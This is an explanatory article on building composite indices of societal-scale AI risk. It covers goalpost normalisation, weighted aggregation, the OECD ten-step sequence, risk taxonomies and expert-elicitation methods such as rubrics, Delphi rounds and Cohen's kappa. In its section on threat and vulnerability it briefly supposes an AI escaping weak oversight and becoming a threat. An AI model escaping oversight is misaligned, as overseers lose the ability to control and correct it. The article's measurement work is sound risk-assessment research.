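# Composite indices for societal-scale AI risk: choosing dimensions, normalising variables and combining them into a total score

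## What a composite risk index is and how one is built

A composite index is a single score that combines several indicators of different things. Governments, international bodies and researchers build them for subjects that no one statistic covers, such as national competitiveness or sustainability. A composite index of societal-scale AI risk would measure the chance and size of harm from AI to whole societies, rather than to single users or firms. Its indicators might include the best AI models' test scores, a yearly count of incidents and experts' ratings of the rivalry between states. These have no common unit, so much of the work in building an index is making them comparable.

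The usual manual for building composite indices, also called composite indicators, is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Such indices were already common by then, and a 2006 review cited in the handbook listed more than 160.

### A worked case: the Human Development Index

The Human Development Index (HDI) of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) is probably the best-known composite index. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give the full calculation, which is short enough to follow for one country, Benin.

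In UNDP's Human Development Index, the unit of assessment (what receives the score) is a country in a given year. The index divides human development into three broad components, called dimensions: a long and healthy life, knowledge, and a decent standard of living. Each dimension needs at least one indicator, a measured or rated variable that represents all or part of it. Life expectancy represents health, and national income per person represents living standards. Knowledge has two indicators, the years of schooling a child can now expect and the years adults have had.

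Nobody can sensibly add years of life to dollars, so the next job is normalisation, which converts indicators in different units to one common scale. UNDP fixes two goalposts for each indicator, a value that scores 0 and a value that scores 1, and places each country between them:

score = (actual value − bottom goalpost) / (top goalpost − bottom goalpost)

| Indicator | Benin, 2023 | Bottom goalpost | Top goalpost | Score |
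|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth (years) | 60.8 | 20 | 85 | 0.628 |
| Expected years of schooling | 10.4 | 0 | 18 | 0.578 |
| Mean years of schooling, adults | 3.2 | 0 | 15 | 0.213 |
| National income per person (2021 dollars, adjusted for local prices) | 3,806 | 100 | 75,000 | 0.550 |

For income UNDP applies the formula to logarithms, on the reasoning that an extra dollar does less for people the more they already have.

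The last step is aggregation, which combines the normalised scores into a total. For Benin, UNDP averages the two schooling scores to get 0.396 for knowledge, then multiplies the three dimension scores together and takes the cube root, which gives an HDI of 0.515. The cube-root method replaced a plain average in 2010.

### The weighted average

The schooling step is an instance of the simplest aggregation rule, the weighted average:

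I = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn, where w1 + w2 + … + wn = 1

Each x is a normalised score, each w is its weight, and I is the result. For Benin's schooling, the weights are equal, so I = 0.5 × 0.578 + 0.5 × 0.213 = 0.396.

Equal weights are still weights, and other people might choose differently. Someone who cares mainly about where a country is heading could put 0.75 on the schooling that children can expect and 0.25 on what adults received in the past. Benin's knowledge score then rises to 0.487 and its HDI to 0.552. UNDP classes a country below 0.550 as having "low" human development, so on the existing cut-offs Benin would move up to "medium" without one more child in school. (UNDP derived the cut-offs from the HDI formula too, so a real change of weights would probably shift them as well.)

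A weighted average also allows compensation, meaning that a good score on one component offsets a bad score on another. The ratio of two components' weights sets the rate at which one offsets the other, so the OECD handbook treats weights in a weighted average as trade-offs, not as measures of importance. With equal weights, a gain of 0.1 in one schooling score always makes up for a loss of 0.1 in the other. UNDP defends this for schooling because many developing countries have adults with little education but are eager to get every child into school. It is much harder to defend for AI risk, where a year with few incidents would cancel out a worsening arms race.

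Several indices of this general kind already exist for AI. IMD, a Swiss business school, rates AI's sophistication, autonomy and ability to act on the physical world for its *AI Safety Clock*, which expresses the danger as minutes to midnight. The clock assesses the world as a whole, while other indices score companies or countries. Mushkani, in *Measuring What Matters*, scores AI producers on how far the people AI affects can shape it, using the formula above with four dimensions, each weighted one quarter.

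### The ten steps

The OECD handbook arranges the work in an "ideal sequence" of ten steps. Each one settles something.

1. *Theoretical framework.* What exactly the builders want to measure, and which dimensions it divides into.
2. *Data selection.* Which indicators stand for each dimension, including stand-ins where the right data do not exist. (If nobody counts the employees who use a computer, the number who have access to one may have to do.)
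3. *Imputation of missing data.* Whether to drop a case with gaps or estimate the missing values, and how.
4. *Multivariate analysis.* Whether the indicators vary together in the way the framework assumed, or whether two of them really measure one thing and would count it twice.
5. *Normalisation.* How to bring the indicators to a common scale, and what to do with extreme values.
6. *Weighting and aggregation.* How much each score counts, and how far a good one may compensate for a bad one.
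7. *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis.* How much the scores and ranks move when the builders change the choices they made in the earlier steps.
8. *Back to the data.* Which indicators drive a given total, so that readers can take it apart again.
9. *Links to other indicators.* How the index correlates with other published measures, such as income per person.
10. *Visualisation.* How to present the result, since a chart or a league table influences what people take from it.

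How the choices depend on each other matters more than the order of the steps. For AI companies, step 3 can largely determine the result. In Mushkani's pilot, even OpenAI, the company with the most public evidence, had evidence for only about 40% of the indicators. Mushkani therefore computes each score three ways, with unknown items counted as zero, left out, or given full marks, and publishes the range. Step 1 can be a project in itself. In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose an index of who holds power over AI, and they spend nearly the whole paper defining power and listing the actors who might have it.

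The sequence fits AI risk badly in two ways. First, the handbook covers indices that compare countries, and step 4 needs many more units than indicators to give reliable results, whereas an index of the whole world gains only one observation a year. Second, the sequence includes no test of predictive validity, which is whether the scores agreed with what later happened. That hardly matters for the HDI, which describes how people live now, but readers of a risk index will want to know its predictive validity because it is about harm that mostly has not occurred.

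### What a score does not mean

If an AI risk index is a weighted average, a score of 60 out of 100 means that its indicators are, on that average, 60% of the way from their bottom goalposts to their top ones. However the indicators are combined, the score does not mean a 60% chance of catastrophe. Few people would read Benin's 0.515 as a 51.5% chance of anything, but a risk score out of 100 is easier to misread because it looks like a percentage.

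An index's builders can change a score even when the thing being scored stays the same. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines ten tests of AI models in four groups, weighted 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%. When the firm behind it introduced harder tests in September 2026 and re-scored the older models, almost every score fell by around six points even though the models had not got worse, according to Globaia's *Artificial Intelligence Observatory*.

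A probability estimate needs an event, a period and some assumptions about what people do in the meantime. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* specifies all three. The 272 experts it surveyed gave, on average, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030 if organisations and governments took no additional measures against AI risks. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. Events could show that these figures are far too high. A 20% chance is also twice as large as a 10% chance, whereas an index score of 60 means twice the risk of a 30 only if the bottom goalposts mark zero risk and risk rises in proportion to the score.

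An index also differs from a forecast, which states what will happen, usually with a date. IMD's *AI Safety Clock makes biggest leap yet* (2025) describes the clock as a "metaphorical risk gauge". It started at 29 minutes to midnight in September 2024 and reached 20 a year later. IMD's *AI Safety Clock moves closer to midnight as agentic AI goes mainstream* (2026) reports a reading of 18 in March. Nothing in the method supports extending this trend to midnight, which would give a date around August 2028, and IMD disclaims any attempt to predict uncontrolled artificial general intelligence, the danger the clock is about. IMD also presents its approach as more rigorous than the "speculative opinions" of experts who give probabilities, which seems too kind to the clock. An expert's estimate of 10% within 30 years could be tested as part of a long enough record of such estimates, but it is hard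 to think of an observation that would show a reading of 18 minutes to be wrong. An index can still turn out to be a useful predictor, but someone has to check whether high readings tend to come before bad events.

A ranking keeps only the order of the scores, not the size of the gaps between them. In UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025), Türkiye is 51st with 0.853, Kuwait 52nd with 0.852 and Antigua and Barbuda 53rd with 0.851. The gap between Antigua and Barbuda and Seychelles, the next country down, is three times as large. A country can also lose places if others improve while its own score stays the same. An index that assesses a single unit, such as the world, produces only a series of scores over time, not a ranking.

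### One number or a dashboard

People want a single number for AI risk for much the same reasons they want one for development. They want to see whether things are getting better or worse and to compare actors, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) does by grading AI companies. They also hope the number will prompt action. Kim and colleagues point to the Human Development Index's influence on policy and argue that an index can attract media coverage, show policymakers where to intervene and help hold powerful actors accountable. However, the same paper lists measuring power as a single number among the common mistakes in the field.

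The OECD handbook quotes the economist Andrew Sharpe's 2004 description of two schools of thought on composite indices. "Aggregators" believe that a summary figure can capture something real and that it draws the attention of the media, and so of policymakers. "Non-aggregators" would stop at a good set of separate indicators, now usually called a dashboard, because they regard the weights used to combine them as arbitrary.

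The United Nations has been publicly debating whether to complement gross domestic product (GDP) with a dashboard, a few headline figures or one composite index. In 2025 the Secretary-General appointed a panel of economists and statisticians to find suitable measures. *Counting What Counts* (UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, 2026) presents the dashboard of 31 indicators on which the panel agreed. The panel conceded that a dashboard's main weakness is that it cannot show whether a country is better off overall when one indicator improves and another deteriorates. It therefore recommended developing a few headline figures too, but could not agree on any, although it described two possible designs. Bizikova and Adhikari found the same split among commentators, some of whom think only a composite can compete with GDP, while others think a single figure defeats the purpose. In September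 the United Nations (2026) reported that views were still divided on whether to have no headline number, a few or one composite index.

The weights in a composite index are arbitrary, as critics say, but keeping the indicators separate doesn't avoid weighting. A minister who looks over 31 indicators and concludes that things got worse has also weighted them, just without writing the weights down. Aggregating at least makes the trade-offs explicit so that others can challenge them, as the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP acknowledges.

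Comparing an AI risk index with GDP shows a more serious problem. GDP is also a weighted sum of very unlike things, from haircuts to steel, but its weights are relative prices, and economic theory gives a reason for using them, as the OECD handbook explains. No market sets a price at which a rise in AI capability trades against a fall in international tension. Sharpe's argument for aggregating based on attention therefore applies fairly well to AI risk, but the argument that an index captures something real is much weaker.

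A total that attracts attention can also hide what matters. Türkiye and Kuwait are 0.001 apart on the HDI, yet in UNDP's figures Kuwaitis live about three years longer and have an income per person more than 60% higher, while children in Türkiye can expect about four more years of school. Two years with the same AI risk score could differ just as much. One could have dangerous models and calm relations between states, and the other weaker models and a crisis, and they would call for different responses. Publishing the dimension scores beside the total, as UNDP does with the HDI's components, solves much of this problem. Non-aggregators still get their dashboard, and anyone who dislikes the weights can try others.

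## Choosing what to rate and along which dimensions

The first step is to decide what the index is for, because its purpose largely determines the unit of assessment. A government deciding where to spend money on emergency planning needs scores for countries or regions. Somebody who wants to know whether the world is getting more dangerous needs one score for the world each year. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) wanted AI developers to consider more than tests of their own models before a release. They chose the country as their unit because the damage a model does depends partly on the society that uses it.

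Next, the index's builders have to decide which harms count and how severe they must be. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, sets the threshold for "catastrophic" at on the order of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. MIT's threshold is lower, at a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, and a single severe hurricane can cause that much damage. MIT also includes intangible harms, such as the collapse of democratic norms, for which it is harder to set a threshold.

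The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) leaves out military AI, while the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) treats military and nuclear uses as central. Both choices are reasonable, but an index that excludes military AI could remain unchanged during a military crisis caused by AI.

Developers of an index can choose its dimensions only after deciding what to rate. People have divided AI risk in at least three ways: by cause, by type of harm and by readiness to respond.

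### By cause: threat, vulnerability and consequence

The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, published its framework in May 2026 with funding from the Future of Life Institute. It borrows a formula from national security:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat covers the actors who might cause harm, their intentions and their capabilities. Vulnerability covers weaknesses in technical systems, institutions or infrastructure that let a threat succeed. Consequence is the resulting harm.

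A shorter briefing, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, applies the formula to cyberattacks. AI increases the threat by speeding up an attack, from reconnaissance to writing the exploit, which makes people who already wanted to attack more capable of it. The vulnerabilities are complex digital systems and staff who fall for tailored deception. The consequences can include damage that spreads to infrastructure, or escalation by a rival government that misreads the attack.

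This division suits policymakers because each factor suggests a different remedy. For an index, the difficulty is keeping the factors apart. The Federation of American Scientists itself expects that AI may raise all three at once, by strengthening attackers, making systems more opaque and leaving less time to respond. One advance in AI could therefore enter the index three times. With highly autonomous AI the boundary between threat and vulnerability also blurs, because weak oversight is a vulnerability until the AI escapes it and becomes a threat itself. (Whether to multiply the factors at all is a separate dispute.)

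The formula also works poorly for risks that involve no attacker. Chin avoids the term "threat modelling" because some AI risks have no clear threat actor. One of Chin's examples is automation that causes mass unemployment and, as a result, political breakdown. I doubt that a score treating every employer in the economy as a threat would be useful.

### By type of harm: the MIT taxonomy

The taxonomy behind MIT's expert survey has 24 risks in seven groups: discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, human-computer interaction, socioeconomic and environmental harm, and failures and limitations of AI systems. Its breadth makes it a good checklist, but an index of societal-scale risk would probably drop some entries, such as AI welfare, which concerns harm to AI systems rather than to societies.

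The larger problem is that many of the 24 risks are causes of harm rather than harms. These include "governance failure", "lack of transparency" and the two risks that MIT's experts judged most severe, "dangerous capabilities" and "competitive dynamics". MIT defines competitive dynamics as a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems. If such a race led a company to release a model with dangerous capabilities and somebody used it for a cyberattack, the same chain of events would raise three of the 24 scores.

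An index that rates only harms, and not their causes, stays near zero until harm occurs. The World Internet Conference ran into this problem when it sorted AI risks into five areas by their impact. It could point to many incidents of fraud and cyberattacks, but had to rely mainly on capability tests and expert assessments for catastrophic and existential risks. An index divided by harm has to use the same kinds of evidence, or it will score the worst risks as if they didn't exist.

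### By readiness to respond: the World Internet Conference's tiers

The World Internet Conference also assessed how prepared 24 countries were for frontier AI risks as of August 31, 2026. It divided readiness into six dimensions: institutions, technical safety, verification, monitoring and response, accountability, and international cooperation. These dimensions contain 22 indicators, which are broken down into 130 yes-or-no questions. Researchers answered the questions from laws, official websites and other public records.

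The answers don't add up to a score. Each indicator instead has five tiers, S, A, B, C and D, with a list of conditions for each, and a country gets the highest tier whose conditions it meets. For the indicator on laws, policies and ethical rules, the conditions are roughly these:

| Tier | Conditions |
|---|---|
| S | A cross-sector AI law, duties for general-purpose or generative models, rules on synthetic content, a national strategy, ethical standards, and a penalty or ban on a specific AI product |
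| A | At least one AI law, bill or rule, and at least one penalty, ban, investigation or regulatory meeting over a specific product |
| B | At least one AI law, bill or rule |
| C | A national strategy and ethical standards |
| D | Less than tier C |

Tiers have the advantage of limiting compensation, so a country cannot make up for a missing law by publishing more strategies. But their thresholds can produce odd results. A bill before the legislature and one investigation are enough for tier A, which the World Internet Conference describes as "relatively stable arrangements". Tier S requires a penalty or ban, so a country whose companies had all behaved well could not reach it.

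The World Internet Conference deliberately gives no country a total or a rank, but it reports the share of assessments in each dimension that reached tier S or A, ranging from 51% for institutions to 27% for accountability. Those percentages count every indicator in a dimension equally, so they still involve some aggregation.

Readiness ratings don't measure the danger itself. If AI became far more capable next year and no government did anything, every country would keep its tiers. Gandhi and colleagues partly address this by combining coping capacity (responding to a shock) and adaptive capacity (longer-term preparation) with vulnerability, meaning the background conditions that make a society easier to harm. Their framework still measures only the society, so the AI has to be tested separately.

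None of the three divisions works alone for a world-level risk index. I suspect most builders will combine them, which is defensible as long as they check for overlaps.

### An earlier decomposition, from 2022

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) made such a mixture in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, when Google's PaLM and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 were new and surprising. They wanted to generate scenarios for national security analysts rather than build an index, but they also had to break AI risk into parts that experts could rate.

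The 14 dimensions fell into three classes. Technological transitions had six dimensions, including AI's capability, how fast it advances and how widely it spreads. Socio-technical ecology had three: race dynamics, the dominant type of risk and technical safety risks. Control had five, covering who develops advanced AI, where, and under what safety measures and governance. The dimensions had 47 conditions between them, each a possible state of the world. Race dynamics, for example, could take the form of cooperation, isolation, monopolisation or an arms race.

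Experts and other informed respondents rated each condition's impact and likelihood. The researchers received 79 surveys on likelihood but only 42 on impact, which respondents found harder to judge. A sudden, fast advance in AI scored highest for impact, at 88 out of 100, followed by an arms race at 86. The researchers then averaged the ratings of conditions in pairs and used a clustering algorithm to sort the pairs into four futures.

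Some of the ratings have dated, such as the likelihood of 42 that respondents gave advanced general AI within 20 years, against 66 for 20 to 40 years. The "region" dimension is more instructive for anyone building an index now. Respondents rated the impact of advanced AI at 20 if it came from the US or Europe and at 66 if it came from the Asia-Pacific. The respondents included defence and intelligence researchers, and the study came out of a US intelligence university. A panel in Beijing might well have given the opposite ratings. Including this dimension would build a view about who ought to win the AI race into the index's score.

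### Four tests for an indicator

Once the dimensions are in place, each needs indicators, and a candidate can fail in several ways.

**Direction.** A higher value on an indicator should always mean more risk or always mean less. AI capability is hard to classify this way. Chin distinguishes harms that come from models succeeding at something people don't want from harms that come from models failing at something people do want. Greater capability increases the first kind of harm and reduces the second, and MIT's taxonomy has an entry for each ("dangerous capabilities" and "lack of capability or robustness"). Even within cybersecurity the direction is unclear, because a model that finds software flaws can help attackers or defenders, depending on who gets to the flaws first. For catastrophic risk, I think index builders can fairly assume that capability raises risk unless defences keep up,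 but they should state that assumption and include a separate indicator for defences.

**Double counting.** Membership of the international standards committee on AI appears twice among the World Internet Conference's 130 questions, and joint international evaluations appear three times. This does little harm as long as nobody adds up the results. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that vulnerability and coping capacity may overlap, since weak hospitals, for example, make a country both more vulnerable to harm and slower to recover. When Gandhi and colleagues applied their framework to Australia, many of their sources were themselves indices, whose totals can hide further overlaps.

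Correlations help to find duplicate dimensions, but different dimensions can also correlate strongly. In Kilian and colleagues' data, the dominant type of risk and technical safety risk correlate at 0.994 and look like duplicates. But race dynamics and the type of developer, which are plainly different, correlate at 0.993. Correlations that high between unrelated dimensions are probably due partly to how people filled in the survey or how the researchers averaged the answers.

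**Coverage.** The indicators together should cover the harm as defined, and each should cover the whole unit of assessment. Coverage often fails because public records have gaps. In the World Internet Conference's assessment, "no" means researchers found no evidence in the listed sources, so a secretive government can look unprepared.

Many convenient indicators count documents about a risk, and that count can change while the risk stays the same. Indicators based on company reports or incident databases have this weakness.

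### Company reports as an indicator

Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a language model to classify what 9,821 annual reports from UK listed companies said about AI. In 2025, 41.2% of reports mentioned AI as a risk, up from 2.8% in 2020. Only 4.3% did so substantively, by describing a specific mechanism along with concrete controls, measurable targets or named systems. Most of the others only named an area of risk, such as compliance.

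An index builder could use either figure, but the choice affects how much the score rises. Substantive disclosure rose from 0.3% to 4.3%, so both figures grew about fourteen- or fifteenfold (though 0.3% was only a handful of reports). On a scale where 0% scores 0 and 100% scores 100, however, substantive disclosure rises by 4 points and the other indicator by 38.

The share of company reports that mention AI risk is not a good measure of the risk itself. In 2025, 68.6% of reports from FTSE 100 companies mentioned AI risk, compared with 6.4% on AIM, London's market for smaller companies. The danger is unlikely to differ by that much. Jaworski and Sutton think AIM's lighter governance rules probably explain part of the gap, and they write that "disclosure is not exposure". The share of reports mentioning AI risk also tripled in 2024, the first full reporting cycle after ChatGPT's release, and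 that rise reflects attention at least as much as danger. A new UK rule that makes many boards declare whether their internal controls worked may push disclosure up again.

The reports rarely describe actual harm. The classifier flagged AI-caused incidents in seven of the 9,821 reports, and when the researchers read the passages, only four reports described real ones. If these data belong in a risk index at all, I would use them to measure how aware companies are of AI risk. Awareness is a form of readiness, so a rise in it would lower the risk score.

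### Incident counts as an indicator

Incidents look more promising because they are harms that happened. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, based on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases. The OECD's monitor, which gathers media reports automatically and includes hazards as well as incidents, has about 4,600 for 2025, up from about 2,700. Both counts are rising, but the OECD's is nearly thirteen times as large.

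It is hard to say how much of the rise is real. The World Internet Conference, which uses the OECD figures, warns that media coverage and changes in collection methods affect them. If a government opens an official channel for reporting AI incidents, its readiness improves, but its incident count probably goes up, which can make the country look worse. Only six of the 24 countries had relatively stable arrangements for incident reporting, so this could happen in many of the others.

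A raw count also ignores severity. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) gives as examples a faked video of Ukraine's president surrendering and American prisons' use of AI to monitor inmates' calls. Each adds one to the total, although only the video could have changed the course of a war. The database also keeps adding cases from past years, so last year's figure may grow after it is first published. Anyone building an index from incident counts should set a minimum severity, use a single source and record the date of each download. These precautions make the series more consistent, but they don't account for unreported incidents.

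### An invented example

The following index and all its numbers are invented. Its unit of assessment is the world in a given year, and its purpose is to show whether the risk of large-scale harm from AI is rising. It has four dimensions, with one indicator each.

| Dimension | Indicator | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Longest task AI completes half the time (hours a skilled person would need) | 2 | 8 | 32 |
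| Incidents | Serious incidents in the year | 180 | 300 | 220 |
| Safeguards | Safeguards gap, rated by experts from 1 to 5 (5 is worst) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Rivalry | Rivalry between states over AI, rated by experts from 1 to 5 (5 is worst) | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The safeguards gap is how far existing protections fall short of what that year's AI requires. By assumption, a higher number means more risk in every row.

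This set of dimensions mixes the three divisions. Capability and rivalry are causes, incidents are harms, and the safeguards gap is the inverse of readiness. The set only partly passes the four tests. The ability to complete longer tasks could help defenders as well as attackers. The safeguards gap already depends on capability, so a leap in capability may count twice, and better safeguards should also reduce incidents. The set also omits slow harms such as unemployment. The fall from 300 incidents to 220 might mean that AI did less damage in Year 3, or that journalists lost interest and reported fewer incidents.

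Even if every figure is accurate, the table doesn't show whether Year 3 was riskier than Year 2. In Year 3, AI could do tasks four times as long and rivalry was worse, but there were fewer serious incidents and the safeguards gap had narrowed.

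## Turning expert judgement into numbers

Two of the four indicators in the invented index, the safeguards gap and rivalry between states, are expert ratings from 1 to 5. Rivalry can't be counted, so its rise from 2 to 4 is only as reliable as the procedure that produced the two ratings. If one person picked both after reading the news, the rise means little. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining numerical judgements from experts, usually with a written scale, independent ratings and an average, and sometimes with rounds of feedback.

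### Writing the scale down

A rubric anchors a scale by describing in writing what each score means. Without one, every expert has to guess what a 4 is. In the invented index, a 2 for rivalry might mean that governments subsidise their own AI companies but still hold safety talks with each other. A 4 might mean that they have ended the talks and restrict each other's access to chips. Experts who disagree about the score for a particular year can then argue about facts, such as whether the talks had ended.

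Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, used an unusually detailed rubric. They worked at SaferAI, a non-profit, and rated the documents in which 12 AI companies describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. The rubric has 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which makes 780 scores in all. Each score is one of seven percentages:

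| Score | How the document treats the criterion |
|---|---|
| 0% | Not mentioned |
| 10% | Barely acknowledged |
| 25% | Partly addressed, with few details |
| 50% | Moderately addressed, with important gaps |
| 75% | Well addressed, with minor gaps |
| 90% | Addressed comprehensively |
| 100% | Meets the highest possible standard |

The steps are smaller at the ends of the scale because distinguishing no mention from a bare mention takes more precision. Each criterion also has a checklist, which in one case includes whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area.

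The median company scored 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 51%. The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, so these scores measure how far a company's document is from an ideal one and don't measure how safe the company is.

One researcher gave the first scores for three of the four dimensions and another did the fourth. Two colleagues then reviewed everything, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. That helps consistency, but people who see a score before forming their own view tend to stay close to it, so this was not independent rating. To compensate, the team published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, and anyone who distrusts one can redo it. (Readers may want to start with G42, which came third. SaferAI had helped to write its document,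 as the researchers disclose.)

The rubric also determines what the score measures. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta at 21%, just above Google DeepMind at 20%, but the Future of Life Institute put Google DeepMind well ahead, with 2.01 points to Meta's 1.32. Stelling and colleagues scored only written commitments and marked down phrases such as "we may consider", which lowered Google DeepMind's score. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also considered test results, research and incidents.

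### Separate grades and a plain average

For the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute had seven outside experts grade nine companies. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, and the experts gave each company one letter grade per domain. The indicators had no fixed weights within a domain, so one expert could base most of a "current harms" grade on military contracts while another relied on safety benchmarks.

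The institute converts letters to numbers on the American grade-point scale, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domains. Anthropic's published letters were these:

| Domain | Letter | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current harms | B− | 2.7 |
| Safety frameworks | B− | 2.7 |
| Existential safety | D+ | 1.3 |
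| Governance and accountability | B | 3.0 |
| Information sharing | B+ | 3.3 |

The six numbers add up to 15.3, so their plain average is 2.55. Someone who thinks that losing control of AI matters more than everything else might give existential safety half the weight and the other five domains a tenth each:

0.5 × 1.3 + 0.1 × (2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 3.0 + 3.3) = 2.05

That turns a C+ into a C, with no change in what any reviewer thought of the company.

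The institute's own total for Anthropic is 2.66, higher than the 2.55 calculated from the published letter grades, because the institute averages the exact domain scores and the letters are rounded. The letters appear to be rounded down, since they give a lower total than the published one for all nine companies, and xAI's total of 0.65 earned an F although a D− is worth 0.7. A published B− could therefore represent any score from 2.7 to just under 3.0.

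Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't check how far the seven reviewers agreed, but their comments suggest that they sometimes disagreed. Some found little to evaluate in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. A stricter rubric would have specified how to score an absence of evidence.

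### Rounds of feedback

In a Delphi study, experts answer alone, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists the core principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. Anonymity makes it harder for a prominent expert to sway the others. A variant called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies to AI, adds a discussion between estimates. To curb overconfidence, experts using IDEA also give each estimate in four steps: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how sure they are that the truth lies in that range.

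*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the MIT survey of 272 experts, a Delphi study with rounds in September, October and November 2025. All three rounds were completed by 214 people. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, so each of the 24 risks had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, an expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm in the five years to 2030, so someone who expected modest harm but feared a disaster could express both.

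MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, published the full scale, which covers ten kinds of harm. Three of them show how it works:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2 Minor | Injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
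| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

Experts were to use the highest level that any kind of harm reached, but the levels don't match well across kinds of harm. Interference in an election sits on the same level as the loss of $10,000, so an expert who thinks about elections and one who thinks about money could foresee the same events and score them differently. A loss of $50 billion has no level, because the researchers left a gap when they raised the financial threshold for "catastrophic" from $10 billion after a pilot. They raised it because some risks already cause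 more damage than that every year.

Besides "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risks, the experts considered "pragmatic mitigations", in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to address them. These were the results for the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5), business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
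|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10% |

With mitigation, five of the 24 risks remained above 10%, including environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%), and all 24 remained above 5%. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

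An index builder could score each risk by its average severity or by its chance of catastrophe, and the choice affects how the risks compare. The top three risks tie on average severity, but the experts thought dangerous capabilities were about 30% more likely than competitive dynamics to cause a catastrophe.

The percentages are also easy to misread. The 21.5% is the average number of points that experts put on "catastrophic", although MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* describes it as the share of experts who chose that level. The interval shows how precisely the study estimated the panel's average, but gives little information about how uncertain the risk itself is. Adding up the 24 figures doesn't give the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the risks overlap and the researchers didn't ask that question.

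### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases to which two raters give the same score. It flatters them when one answer is very common. Suppose two people each flag 10% of documents as dangerous. If they flagged at random, they would still agree on 82% of documents (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

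If two raters agree on 90% of items but would agree on 82% by chance, kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Fleiss' kappa also corrects for chance agreement, but works for larger groups. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) cites a study in which three experts sorted tweets into positive, negative and neutral and reached a kappa of 0.72. For ratings from 1 to 5, a weighted kappa is better, because the basic version treats 4 versus 5 as the same size of disagreement as 1 versus 5.

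Delphi studies often set a threshold for consensus. When Saeri and colleagues asked how vulnerable various groups were to each risk, they required at least 90% of answers to fall within one point of the median and more than 60% to fall exactly on it. Experts reached consensus on 81% of the cases with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but on only 14% of those with "moderately vulnerable". The researchers set no threshold for severity, where experts disagreed most about the likelihood of catastrophe. Publishing only the average in an index would hide that disagreement.

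High agreement among raters doesn't show that they are right, because feedback can make them converge on a wrong answer as easily as on a right one.

### Strict and lenient raters

Averaging works badly when raters use the same scale differently. If the invented index's rivalry panel replaced several lenient members with strict ones between Year 1 and Year 3, some of the rise from 2 to 4 would come from the change of panel.

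The AI Safety Index may have a version of this problem. The institute assigned reviewers to the domains they knew best, so a harsh reviewer would lower the grades in only those domains, rather than in all of them equally as would happen if everyone graded everything. Existential safety came out as the industry's weakest domain, perhaps partly because stricter reviewers graded it. Outsiders can't check this without the individual grades.

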